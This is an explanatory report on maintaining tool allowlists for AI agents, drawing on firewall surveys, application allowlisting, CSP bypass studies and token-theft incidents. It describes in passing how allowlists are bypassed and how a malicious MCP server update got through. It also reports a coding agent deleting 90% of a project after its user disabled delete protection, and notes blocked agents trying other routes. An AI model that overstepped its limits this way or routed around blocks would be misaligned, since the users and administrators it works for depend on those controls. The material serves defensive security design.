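A firewall sits between two networks, such as a company's office and the internet, and controls which packets (the small units in which computers send data) may cross. It compares each packet with a list of rules from the top down, as Inventive HQ's *How to Build and Test Firewall Rules* explains. A rule specifies a source, a destination, a protocol and a port, which is a number that usually indicates a service such as web or email. The firewall applies only the first rule that matches. If no other rule matches, a final rule blocks the packet.

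Suppose the support company's firewall has four rules, numbered 1, 3, 4 and 5 below. An administrator then adds rule 2 so that the ticketing vendor's engineers can connect and fix a fault.

| Rule | From | To | Service | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | Web server | Web | Allow |
| 2 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Any | Allow |
| 3 | Anywhere | Ticket database | Any | Deny |
| 4 | Anywhere | Mail server | Email | Allow |
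| 5 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Any | Deny |

A stranger then tries to open the company's shared drive from the internet. Before the change, the stranger's packets matched none of the first three rules, so rule 5 blocked them. Now they match rule 2, and the firewall lets them in without reaching rule 5.

*Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) calls a rule "shadowed" if earlier rules match every packet it could apply to. Rule 2 shadows all three rules below it. The list still ends with "deny everything", so an administrator who checks only the last line would think the firewall was working as before.

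A rule's effect depends on its position as well as its wording. If the administrator had put the broad rule just below rule 3, the ticket database would have stayed protected while everything else was exposed. If the broad rule had been at the bottom, below rule 5, it would never have applied.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected mistakes in a list of permissions to block something, so that people would notice. A mistake that lets in the vendor's engineers allows too much instead, and nobody has a reason to complain because everyone's work continues.

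### Two surveys of real firewalls

Companies rarely show their firewall rules to outsiders, because an attacker could use them. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University got access to some by developing software that checks such rules for errors. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) covers 37 rule sets, and *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) covers a newer and larger sample.

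| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 from Check Point firewalls | 54 from Check Point and 30 from Cisco firewalls |
| Years of collection | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Types of error checked | 12 | 36 |
| Example of a serious error | Almost 80% allowed any service in from outside | Over 60% had a rule allowing any service to any destination |
| Expected number of error types | ln(complexity) + 1.5 | 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10 |

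In the first study, nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. One firewall had a single error, and the rest had more. In the second study, 42% of the firewalls allowed outsiders to reach Microsoft's file-sharing services, which several internet worms had used to spread. The rule allowing any service to any destination resembles rule 2 in the example, although in some firewalls it applied only to traffic from particular sources.

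Wool measured complexity differently in the second study. He scored a Check Point firewall by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections, then adding the number of named objects, such as groups of computers, that the rules could refer to. A firewall with the median value for each has 79 rules, 4 connections and 572 objects, so it scores 79 × 4 + 572 = 888. The formula predicts about 14 of the 36 types of error for that score, and eight more for a firewall ten times as complex.

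Longer lists may have had more errors partly because Wool counted each type of error once if any rule caused it. A longer list has more chances to contain each type, even if its administrator is just as careful. But an attacker needs only one bad rule, so longer lists are still more dangerous. Some small lists also had many errors. In the first study, every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity score below 100, but so did two with at least six.

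Wool advised companies to keep each rule set small by giving each new section of their network its own firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one.

The samples weren't random, because the rule sets came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, and these may have had worse firewalls than most. Wool also co-founded AlgoSec, a company that sells this kind of audit software. The studies counted breaches of general guidelines as errors regardless of what each company needed, so some may have been deliberate choices.

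Safer defaults helped less than one might expect. Version 4.1 of Check Point's software switched off three overly broad rules by default and added a setup wizard that could prevent two more errors. In Wool's first study, the average number of errors fell from 9.63 in older versions to 7.17 in version 4.1 and later, a drop of about 2.5 rather than five, probably because companies that upgraded kept their old rules. Anthropic similarly left existing Claude roles at "Always allow" and applied the stricter default only to new ones.

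In the second study, newer software made no significant difference. All 36 errors came from rules that administrators wrote, and a vendor's default doesn't correct those rules.

These figures are more than twenty years old, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable later survey. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017), a thesis on checking firewalls mathematically, examined individual firewalls but didn't estimate an error rate. One, with rules from 2003, blocked a file-sharing program during working hours and could accept almost everything else. Another was the main firewall of a medium-sized company, and its administrator confirmed that it worked exactly as intended. Complex firewalls can evidently be correct, but it is unclear how many are today.

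### Lists of approved programs

Application allowlisting applies default-deny to the programs on a computer. In a 2015 guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone contrast it with antivirus software, which blocks programs known to be bad and allows all others.

An administrator can identify an approved program in several ways, which differ in what else they allow.

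| What the list records | What else can run | When the list needs a new entry |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Any malicious file with the same name | When a program has a new name |
| Folder | Any file that someone manages to put there | When a program is in a new folder |
| Publisher's digital signature | The publisher's other programs, and old versions with known flaws | When there is a new publisher or signing key |
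| Cryptographic hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents) | Nothing else | At every update |

Sedgewick and colleagues generally prefer to combine signatures and hashes, though they warn that this can be a lot of work. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency that advises on cyber security, accepts hashes, publisher rules that also name the product, and folders that ordinary users can't change. ASD rejects file names because anyone can change them, and GitHub warns against identifying MCP servers by name for the same reason.

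Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend starting in a monitoring mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked but lets everything run. An organisation can then see which programs people use and add the legitimate ones to the allowlist before it starts blocking. The support company could do this with its agent by logging every tool call for a few weeks. The log would also include any harmful calls, so someone would still have to review each tool before approving it.

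ASD calls the method one of the most effective ways to protect a system. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, it can stop most malware when properly configured and can be much better than antivirus software against previously unseen malware. Neither source gives measurements to support these claims. The reasoning is sound, since a program that can't start can't do much harm, but it doesn't show how many attacks an allowlist stops in practice.

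An approved program can also do harm. Attackers use programs that come with Windows and that most allowlists approve, a practice called "living off the land". ASD therefore tells organisations to block the approved programs that Microsoft lists as commonly abused by attackers. This adds a blocklist to a default-deny system and, like other blocklists, it misses whatever Microsoft didn't think to include.

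Many organisations struggle to meet the full standard. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports a survey that 94% of Australian federal government bodies answered. The share that met the second of three levels for application control was 57% in 2022–23, 36% in 2023–24 and 48% in 2024–25. The fall came after ASD moved two requirements, Microsoft's blocklist and a yearly review of the rules, down to that level. Many organisations evidently had an allowlist but lacked at least one of these. The survey doesn't show whether the organisations that met the standard suffered fewer attacks.

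### Who does the approving?

Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an organisation will need dedicated staff to maintain an allowlist. They recommend allowlisting most strongly for high-risk computers and consider it generally impractical for home and small-office computers that nobody manages centrally. This supports the earlier guess about why vendors set looser defaults for small companies.

In large companies, a central team can't keep up with everyone's requests for new software. *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes how Google let employees vote instead. When Google's software blocks an unknown program, it shows the employee a malware scan and lets them vote to allow the program. Once enough people have voted for it, only those voters can run it. Everyone can run it after it reaches a second,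 much higher number of votes. If anyone flags the program as malware, voting stops until an administrator has looked at it.

This limits the damage from a bad decision to the computers of the people who made it. A company could similarly let a few employees use a new connector before everyone else does. That would contain the damage less well, though, because an agent can delete records that the whole company shares.

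Google also had to make exceptions for people who write software, since they create new programs all day. An administrator can approve a compiler, which turns code into a program, and everything it produces can then run on that machine. Developers can also ask to switch their computers to a default-allow mode, which blocks only known bad programs. Coding agents would need similar exceptions because they constantly write and run new code. An attacker who can influence that code would benefit from the exceptions too.

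Figma, a design software company, introduced program allowlisting on all its laptops over about three months. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026), a summary of Figma's own account, the company started in monitoring mode and used the results to write its list. It ended up with about 150 company-wide rules and 80,000 rules that software generated from installed packages. The typical employee also had three personal rules.

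Once the system had stabilized, 95% of employees apparently had no more than three or four programs blocked in a week. Employees resolved more than 90% of blocks through a self-service process in the company's chat application, without help from the security team.

These figures are encouraging for anyone worried that default-deny will stop people working, but they measure inconvenience, not protection. Self-service also moves much of the decision back to the employee, so it resembles default-ask, and people often approve bad requests when asked. Figma employees do have more time to think than users of agents, because they get three or four questions a week rather than 50 in one session.

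### Approved websites that served unsafe scripts

The best evidence on how allowlists fail comes from web security. In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts a script into a page on another organisation's website. The visitor's browser runs the script as if it were the website's own, so the script can read the visitor's data or act in their name. Content Security Policy (CSP) defends against this by letting the website send the browser a list of the hosts from which the page may load scripts. The browser refuses scripts from anywhere else.

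Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, extracted 26,011 different policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. Their automated checks found a way around 94.72% of them. A policy could have several faults:

- **Inline scripts:** 84.38% of the policies allowed scripts written directly into the page, which is where an attacker would insert one.
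- **Unsafe hosts:** 75.81% approved at least one host that an attacker could use to run a script of their own.
- **Wildcards:** 22.12% approved scripts from any host.
- **Plugins:** 12.04% restricted scripts but not plugins such as Flash, which could run scripts too.

Exceptions for inline scripts and wildcards make an allowlist ineffective, much like rule 2 in the firewall. Many websites had been built with inline scripts and would have needed extensive rewriting to work without them. Some developers may have allowed inline scripts with the intention of removing the exception later.

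Weichselbaum and colleagues could still bypass 51.05% of the 2,437 policies that had neither of these exceptions, mostly because of unsafe hosts, which appeared in 41.65%.

A host can be unsafe to approve even if it is neither malicious nor faulty. Many hosts offered data through JSONP, a method in which the page requests a script and chooses the name of the function that the script will call. An attacker can put code in place of the name, and the approved host sends that code back as a script. The browser runs the script because it came from a host on the list.

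Other hosts stored copies of AngularJS, a popular programming library that executes templates it finds in a page. An attacker who could insert text into a page could load the library from an approved host and write the attack as a template. This worked even if the website had never used AngularJS.

Neither feature was dangerous on its own, so the people who ran these hosts had no reason to remove it. They might not have known that another website's security depended on their hosts. Of the 15 hosts that websites approved most often, 14 had a feature of this kind, though two of them were dangerous only if the policy also allowed text to run as code.

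Very short lists were fairly safe, but longer lists were much less secure. The median policy approved 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of the policies with lists of that length. Fixing only the ten hosts that caused the most bypasses would have achieved little. Attackers could use those ten to bypass 68% of all policies, but if the ten had removed their unsafe features, attackers could still have bypassed 66% through other hosts.

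### Approving each script instead of its host

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that operators of a complex website couldn't maintain a secure list of approved hosts, and recommended approving individual scripts instead.

A **nonce** is a random value that the website uses only once. The server sends it to the browser in the policy and attaches it to every script that the developers intended to include. The browser runs only scripts with that value. An attacker can insert a script that points to an approved host, but can't guess the nonce, so the script doesn't run.

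A **hash** identifies a script by its contents. The browser calculates the hash of the script it received and compares it with those in the policy, so changing a single character stops the script from running.

A nonce confirms that the developers chose to load a script, but if the script comes from another company's server, that company can still change it. A hash approves the exact contents, so the developers have to update it whenever the script changes legitimately. For an agent's tools, a hash resembles approving one fixed version of a server, which would have stopped the update that made postmark-mcp malicious, while a nonce would not have.

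Nonces created a practical problem, because approved scripts often load further scripts that don't have one. The researchers proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which makes the browser trust any script that an approved script loads in the normal way and ignore the list of approved hosts. This is more convenient, but if an attacker can change the address from which an approved script loads another, the browser will run the attacker's script. A list of hosts might have prevented this.

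Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users, introduced a list of allowed hosts in February 2015. Its developers had to make five major changes to the list that year as the application changed. The list grew to 15 long addresses and still included an unsafe one. The developers then switched to nonces with "strict-dynamic" and had not needed to change the policy again by the time of the study. The researchers, who worked at Google and were promoting their own proposal, also reported using it with little effort on several other Google products.

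A website can also send two policies, one with nonces and one with a list of hosts, and the browser runs only scripts that satisfy both. A security team can use the list to limit which companies' scripts developers may include, while the nonces block scripts that an attacker inserts. The support company could combine approvals similarly, first deciding which vendors' servers to consider, then which of their tools its agent may call.

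### Smaller units, shorter lists and fewer exceptions

When a site adds a host to its CSP list for one useful script, it also approves everything else the host serves. Likewise, an allowlist entry for "ticketing server" approves every tool on that server. The web study therefore supports listing individual tools. It also suggests that reviewers should ask what else an approved supplier offers, even if nobody at the company plans to use it.

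Smaller units usually mean more entries, which seems to conflict with Wool's advice to keep lists short. But the danger comes mainly from broad rules and from rules that interact in ways an administrator has to work out. Figma's experience suggests that a long list can be manageable when its rules are generated. Each of its 80,000 generated rules came from a known package, so nobody had to write or understand them individually. A host could likewise record the exact name and description of every approved tool, with the reviewer making only one decision per tool.

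A list of exact tool names also avoids the problem in the five-rule example. Each entry covers one tool and no two entries overlap, so their order doesn't matter. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* describes a way to rewrite firewall rules so that they have this property too. An agent's allowlist loses this property once someone adds an entry such as "all tools on this server".

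Wool's advice to install another firewall also applies to agents. Giving the ticketing tools and the shared drive to separate agents guards against the lethal trifecta and keeps each agent's allowlist short.

Exceptions need the most attention, because a single one can cancel the rest of the policy. The broadest exceptions were common in both fields and were probably often the quickest way to get something working. An administrator who approves a general "run a command" tool to solve one urgent problem makes the same mistake. Before adding an exception, it's worth checking which existing rules would still have any effect.

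### Where the firewall analogy breaks down

A firewall reads a few fixed fields in each packet, so two administrators will agree on whether a rule matches a given packet, and software can calculate everything that a rule set allows. *Provably Secure Networks* did this for real firewalls and produced diagrams of which machines could reach which others.

A host can check a tool's name against its allowlist just as precisely, but a broad tool, such as one that runs any database query, can do very different things under one name. Checking the inputs too helps when they are simple, such as a recipient or a folder, but much less when the input is a program the agent has just written.

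Firewalls have a milder version of this problem. A company with a public website has to allow web traffic to its web server, and that traffic can include attacks. A basic firewall rule can limit who contacts the server, but not what they ask it to do. The rule is still useful because it blocks outside connections to the company's other machines.

A more fundamental difference is that agents act on instructions they find in text. Application allowlisting has a closer equivalent in interpreters, programs that read and run scripts. Sedgewick and colleagues note that some allowlisting products can't approve individual scripts and can only allow or block the interpreter. Approving the interpreter in such a product lets any script run. An approved agent with powerful tools is similar, except that an ordinary email can serve as the script.

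AngularJS is an even closer match because it was a legitimate library from an approved host, and it executed templates in the page regardless of who had written them. Nonces solved that problem by letting the browser refuse to load the library unless the developers had asked for it. There is no equivalent for the sentences an agent reads, so trust labels restrict the agent's later actions instead.

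Refusals also have different effects. Blocking a packet to an unused port does the company no harm, though the attacker who sent it might try another way in. A blocked agent may leave an employee's work undone or try another route itself, so a clear way to report refusals matters much more for agents than for a firewall blocking outside traffic.

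## What keeps an allowlist from going out of date?

Even a carefully chosen allowlist becomes outdated. Suppose the support company approved its ticketing server in March for one project, at one employee's request. A year later, the project may be over, the vendor may have released a dozen updates, and the employee may work somewhere else, but the entry still gives the agent access to the server.

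An allowlist entry can go out of date in four ways: nobody needs it any more, it permits more than the work requires, the data source or tool it covers has changed, or the person responsible for it has left. One entry can have all four problems, and each needs a different remedy.

### Entries that nobody needs

People ask for access when a task fails without it, but no failure prompts anyone to remove that access once the task is done. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of mobile apps, found that developers had several reasons to add permissions to an app but rarely had one to remove them.

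Since Android 11, Android has removed permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. In May 2021, *What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) reported that the system had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days. This figure presumably counts the same app separately on each phone. We can't calculate a rate without the total number of apps and phones, but many people had evidently left access in place for apps they had stopped using.

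Unneeded access matters most when someone else obtains it. Companies that use Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, often connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection relies on OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one service act in another without the user's password. Drift also held refresh tokens, which a service can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so a customer who connects Drift once may give it access for years.

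According to The Record, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and also got into Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

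Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that the theft had also affected Drift's connections to other services, including a very small number of Google email accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

One victim of the breach, the identity theft protection company SpyCloud, had apparently stopped using Drift. Its *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes SpyCloud as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift. A token connecting Drift to SpyCloud's Salesforce data still worked, and SpyCloud cancelled it only after learning of the breach. SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a customer, so the token may have been unnecessary for weeks or years.

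Promptly removing unneeded entries would have protected former Drift customers, but it would have done little for companies that still used Drift, because they would have renewed the connection at any review. Those companies could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records or by making tokens expire sooner.

The attacker used the stolen tokens directly, without going through any customer's agent, so an allowlist in a host would have had no tool call to check. When the support company stops using a connector, it therefore has to delete the allowlist entry and also revoke the token at the service that issued it. If it only deletes the entry, its own agent loses access, but a thief with a copy of the token can still use it.

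### Entries that permit too much

Some entries are too broad from the start, and people add them faster than they remove them. Claude Code users can write rules that let chosen shell commands (instructions typed to the computer) run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one such rule by hand. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything.

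Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, but very broad rules are common either way. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule has a very broad one. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about half of that group has a very broad one, or roughly a quarter of all active users.

The share was also growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That pace can't last, since it would take the share from 49.5% to 100% within a year, but it suggests that few people delete their rules. A developer who approves Python to run one script has no reason to reconsider, because the prompts have stopped. The rule doesn't look abandoned either, since the agent may use it every day.

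Anthropic's automated reviewer ignores these very broad rules while it is active, so that commands can't skip its check. But the rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone could write a rule in June, forget it, and reactivate it months later by pressing two keys.

A single broad grant of permissions can expose a whole company. In June 2025 Context AI released an office product whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) says that at least one employee of Vercel, a web host, appears to have signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" permissions. An attacker broke into Context AI's systems in March 2026, probably stole users' tokens, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, where Vercel keeps its email and documents.

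According to Vercel (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and from there got into internal systems. The attacker then read settings that some customers had stored with Vercel, which can include passwords and access keys. Vercel did not close the incident until October.

Context AI says that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access, though Context AI has an interest in sharing the blame. Vercel wasn't a Context AI customer, so a list of Vercel's approved suppliers would probably not have included the product, and checking that list for outdated entries would not have revealed the grant.

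Context AI shut the product down after detecting the break-in, but the attacker had already taken the tokens. Shutting down a service doesn't by itself cancel credentials that someone has copied.

Offering narrower choices at the start can prevent some outdated permissions. Android added an "only this time" option for location access, and N-Marandi reported that about 80% of the time, users who had the option chose to share less. A one-time permission also leaves no entry on the list to go out of date.

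### Items that have changed and owners who have left

Updates often change an approved server's tools and can make the server malicious, as happened with postmark-mcp. An approved supplier can also change in less visible ways. Salesloft bought Drift in 2024. A customer that approved Drift before then might have reviewed Drift's security carefully, but the attacker spent months in Salesloft's GitHub account. The customer could not have learned from comparing tool lists or code that its review no longer covered every company it relied on.

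A company should therefore repeat a review when a supplier changes hands or reports a breach, as well as when the software changes.

There is less evidence about entries whose owner has left, and there doesn't seem to be a published count of approved connectors that have lost their owner. The problem is familiar enough that Microsoft publishes a guide for Power Platform administrators on cleaning up "orphaned objects", such as apps and flows that no longer have an owner. SpyCloud's token may be another example. SpyCloud gives no explanation, but the people who decided to stop using Drift may not have known that somebody had to disconnect it.

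Shared credentials make it harder to remove a former employee's access. Errico and colleagues describe companies that give every employee the same token for an MCP server. When someone leaves, the company has to issue a new token and update everyone's configuration, which the researchers consider unworkable for a large team. The logs also record every action under one identity, so an administrator can't tell who still uses the connector. If employees sign in individually, the company can cancel one person's access without affecting anyone else.

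### Naming an owner and setting an end date

A reviewer can prevent much of the later trouble by recording more than the item's name. For the tool that creates tickets, the support company's record might look like this:

| Field | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| Item | The create-ticket tool on the vendor's server, with the server's exact address |
| Purpose | Opening a ticket when a customer complains by email |
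| Owner | The head of customer support, with a deputy |
| Approved form | The tool's description and inputs on the day of approval |
| Last used | Filled in by the host after each call |
| End date | Six months after approval |

The owner should be somebody who knows whether the work still needs the tool, which usually means a person in the team that uses it and not the administrator who keeps the list. The company can then handle changes in a fixed order:

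1. When an owner leaves or changes jobs, the personnel system notifies the administrator, and the deputy takes over the entry.
2. If there is no deputy and nobody accepts the entry within, say, two weeks, the host suspends it.
3. A month before the end date, the host sends the owner the record and asks whether to renew, narrow or remove the entry.
4. If nobody answers by the end date, the host blocks the tool and the administrator revokes any token that only this tool needed.

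An end date removes an entry that everybody ignores, which would otherwise stay on the list for good. Removing an entry that somebody still needs is the kind of mistake Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, because that person will complain. An expiry can interrupt work, so the host should warn the owner beforehand and make it easy to restore an entry that lapsed by accident.

### Removing access after disuse

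The host can also automatically remove entries that nobody uses. Browsers and phones already do this on a large scale, though they differ in what counts as use and how long they wait.

| Software | What counts as use | Waiting time | What the rule spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A visit to the website | 60 days | Permissions that cover more than one site, and sites whose permissions the user has restored |
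| Android | Opening the app | At least three months | Some apps and permissions that a company controls, and apps the user exempts |
| Firefox (test version) | A click or keystroke on the website | 13 months | Sites for which the browser has no record of use |

Chrome returns a site's permissions to their default settings 60 days after the user's last visit, according to its source code (Chromium, 2025). The site then usually has to ask again. Chrome records what it removed so that the user can restore it. If the user does, Chrome doesn't automatically remove that site's unused permissions again.

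The same code skips any permission whose pattern covers more than one site, because Chrome doesn't track visits for those. This makes technical sense, but it exempts the broadest permissions. An allowlist for agents would have the same gap if the host recorded use only for individual tools and not for an entry such as "all tools on this server".

In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that Google would extend Android's automatic reset of unused apps' permissions to phones running Android 6 or later. The reset was on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later, but users could turn it on for others. They said it happens after an app has gone unused for "a few months", which 9to5Google put at three months or more. Developers whose apps work mainly in the background can ask the user for an exemption, since people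 may depend on such an app without ever opening it.

Notifications also needed a different rule, because a website can keep sending them to someone who never visits. Agarwal reported in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that users interact with fewer than 1% of notifications. Chrome therefore removes the notification permission when a site sends many notifications and the user rarely responds. In Google's tests, this greatly reduced the number of notifications but barely changed total clicks on them, so the removed permissions were mostly ones people weren't using.

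In *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*, Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) credited Chrome's protections with cutting Android notifications by more than 7 billion a day in 2026. That total also includes the effects of work against networks of abusive sites and limits on how fast websites can send messages, so it doesn't show how much automatic removal achieved.

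Firefox is more cautious and removes unused permissions only in Nightly, a test version of the browser, according to Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry*. It waits 13 months, which is long enough that a site somebody uses once a year, for example to file a tax return, would keep its permissions. If Firefox has no record of when the user last interacted with a site, it never removes that site's permissions. Mozilla therefore records interactions even where the feature is off, so that it will have the data when it turns the feature on. A company could similarly log its agents' tool calls for some months before it starts removing entries from its allowlist.

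Use is harder to interpret with agents because the model chooses which tools to call. An agent might call a customer-rating tool in every task even though nobody reads the ratings, and each call would restart the tool's inactivity timer. An attacker's calls would restart it too. A record of which employee or scheduled job started the task would help an owner tell whether anyone wants the result.

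### Pinning versions and reviewing what changed

Removing unused entries doesn't help when an item in daily use changes. The remedy is to approve one fixed version, a practice called pinning, and to review each update before it runs.

Errico and colleagues want every update to get a full review of the server's code, the other software it depends on, its licence and the vendor's terms, along with a scan for malware and passwords. They would also keep approved servers in an internal registry and prevent employees from installing servers from public sources.

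Fully reviewing every server update is a lot of work. The 515 servers in Liu and colleagues' collection had an average of 18 past versions each, so a company with 20 typical servers would face hundreds of reviews over the servers' lifetimes. It would probably start approving updates without reading them.

Reviewing updates would be more manageable if reviewers compared each one with the approved version. For postmark-mcp, a line-by-line comparison with the previous version would have shown the one malicious line by itself. This works less well when the update is large or the change is in another package that the server loads.

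A remote server gives the company no code to compare, but the host can at least save each tool's name, description and inputs at approval. The host can then compare these with what the server sends at every connection, and block any tool that differs until a reviewer has read the new text.

Pinning also delays fixes. A company that had pinned a version of mcp-remote with the flaw described earlier would have stayed exposed until it approved the corrected version. Security fixes therefore need faster review than new features, and because automatic updates are off, someone has to watch for announcements of flaws in pinned versions.

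### Inventories and periodic reviews

Before removing an entry, an administrator needs to know what will stop working. The Power Platform inventory, which Microsoft tells administrators to check before they activate an allowlist, has shown this in preview since June 2026. It covers individual operations as well as whole connectors, and for agents it shows whether a connector serves as a tool or a knowledge source. Microsoft describes it as a way to find everything affected when a connector has a security problem or an administrator wants to block it.

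An inventory is just as useful in an emergency. After the Drift theft, Larsen and colleagues told customers to review every service connected to their Drift account and replace each one's credentials. Vercel published the identifier of the compromised Context AI app and urged all Google Workspace administrators to check for it immediately. A company with a current inventory could act on such advice in minutes.

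Administrators should build the inventory from the services themselves as well as from the allowlist. Google Workspace could show that an employee had connected Context AI even if nobody had registered the connection. The inventory should also include the date of each connector's last call, because a connector can remain attached to an abandoned flow.

In periodic recertification, people review the whole list at fixed intervals. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to review their firewall rules at least every six months. A reviewer checks whether each rule still has a business reason and removes those that don't. Microsoft also recommends regular reviews for its advanced connector policies, but its notice, as copied by itelio, gives no interval.

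Reviewing the whole allowlist at once lets someone notice that two entries are dangerous in combination, or that a broad entry has made several narrow ones redundant. Individual end dates aren't enough for catching these problems, because each owner sees only their own entry. But a reviewer who must decide on 150 entries in one afternoon is likely to get the same approval fatigue as a user who faces 150 prompts. The support company could have owners renew their entries on separate dates throughout the year, and have an administrator check the full list for dangerous combinations twice a year.

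Such a review is also the best chance to narrow an entry that is in constant use. If an agent is allowed to run any Python program, the reviewer can find the programs it has run in the log and replace the general rule with approval for those programs, provided the agent can't edit them.

### How quickly unneeded entries build up

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates what regular renewal can achieve. Suppose the support company approves 10 new entries a month and needs each for 12 months on average. Suppose also that a need is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has lasted, so the lengths follow an exponential distribution.

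If nobody removes anything, the list has 360 entries after three years. The number still needed after t months is 10 × 12 × (1 − e^(−t/12)), which is about 114 for t = 36. The other 246 (68%) are stale, meaning nobody needs them any more. The number of needed entries levels off at 120, while stale entries keep accumulating at almost 10 a month.

Now suppose every entry expires after six months unless its owner renews it, and owners renew exactly the entries that are still needed. An entry needed today has a probability of e^(−6/12), or about 0.6065, of still being needed in six months. In the long run, the list contains 60 entries in their first six months, 60 × 0.6065 in their second, and so on, which adds up to 60 / (1 − 0.6065), or about 152. Of these, 120 are needed and 32 are stale because the need ended after they were added or last renewed.

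Owners decide every six months whether to keep each entry, which comes to about 25 decisions a month (152 / 6). Ten of those end in removal. Keeping the list current therefore takes two and a half times as many decisions as adding to it, although each one should be quicker than a first review.

Owners also make mistakes, and the most likely one is renewing an entry just in case. Suppose they wrongly renew half of the unneeded entries each time they come up. Half then stay for another six months, a quarter for six months after that, and so on, so the average unneeded entry stays six months longer. With 10 entries becoming unneeded every month, that means 60 more stale entries, or about 92 in total. The number of decisions rises to 35 a month because the list is longer.

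The table gives the long-run results for other intervals.

| Time between renewals | Stale entries, no mistakes | Decisions a month | Stale entries, half wrongly renewed | Decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 45 | 46 | 55 |
| 6 months | 32 | 25 | 92 | 35 |
| 12 months | 70 | 16 | 190 | 26 |

Reviewing entries carefully every six months leaves fewer stale ones than reviewing them carelessly every three months, and takes less than half the work. If owners approve most renewals without thinking, a company would do better to show them when each tool was last used than to ask them more often. Asking more often could also raise the error rate, which the model holds fixed.

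Automatic removal after disuse would work well in this model. If the agent called every needed tool at least once in 60 days and never called an unneeded one, a 60-day rule would leave about 20 stale entries. Firefox's 13-month period would leave about 130. Real use doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, and a 60-day rule would also remove a tool that the company needs only for its annual accounts. The owner could exempt a few such tools and give them an end date instead.

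The model counts every stale entry equally, but a forgotten rule that lets an agent run any program can do far more damage than one that allows a search tool. If owners can't keep up with 25 decisions a month, they should review the broadest entries first.

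## When is blocking better than asking, isolating or automatic review?

Reviewing new tools and renewing old approvals takes staff time, and somebody usually has to wait for the decision. Blocking is worthwhile only if the review prevents enough harm to outweigh the work and delay, and if no less burdensome safeguard would prevent most of that harm.

### What blocking costs an organisation

If an employee of the support company asks for a translation tool on Monday and a reviewer approves it on Friday, the company loses four days of whatever the tool would have saved. Figma avoided most such waits by letting employees resolve blocks themselves, but a connector that reads customers' messages should be reviewed more carefully than that.

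Yan's experiment and the ConLeash study counted prompts and approvals but did not measure how long requests wait for review. A company can measure this itself by recording when each request arrives, when somebody answers it, and how many hours reviewers spend on it. Those hours will vary a lot, because reading four tool descriptions takes minutes, while the full code review that Errico and colleagues want for every update could take days.

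Blocking can also push staff towards unapproved tools. TechInformed reports that 82% of enterprises in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, published in April 2026, had AI agents they hadn't known about. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey. The survey doesn't show that blocking was the cause, since some of these enterprises may have had no rule against such agents.

There is better evidence that people get around permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Prompts interrupt people far more often than a blocked connector does, so these figures probably overstate how many people would evade a block.

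*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of them, automatic approval by the user contributed to the problem. One person switched off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These reports show how strict controls can backfire but not how often, because people rarely report an agent that behaved well.

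### A simple test

A company can compare blocking a new item until somebody reviews it with allowing it and never reviewing it. Blocking is cheaper on average when

p × q × L > r + v × d

where p is the chance that the item causes serious harm, q is the share of harmful items that the review catches, and L is the loss if harm occurs. On the other side, r is the cost of the review, v is the value the company forgoes each day it waits, and d is the number of days.

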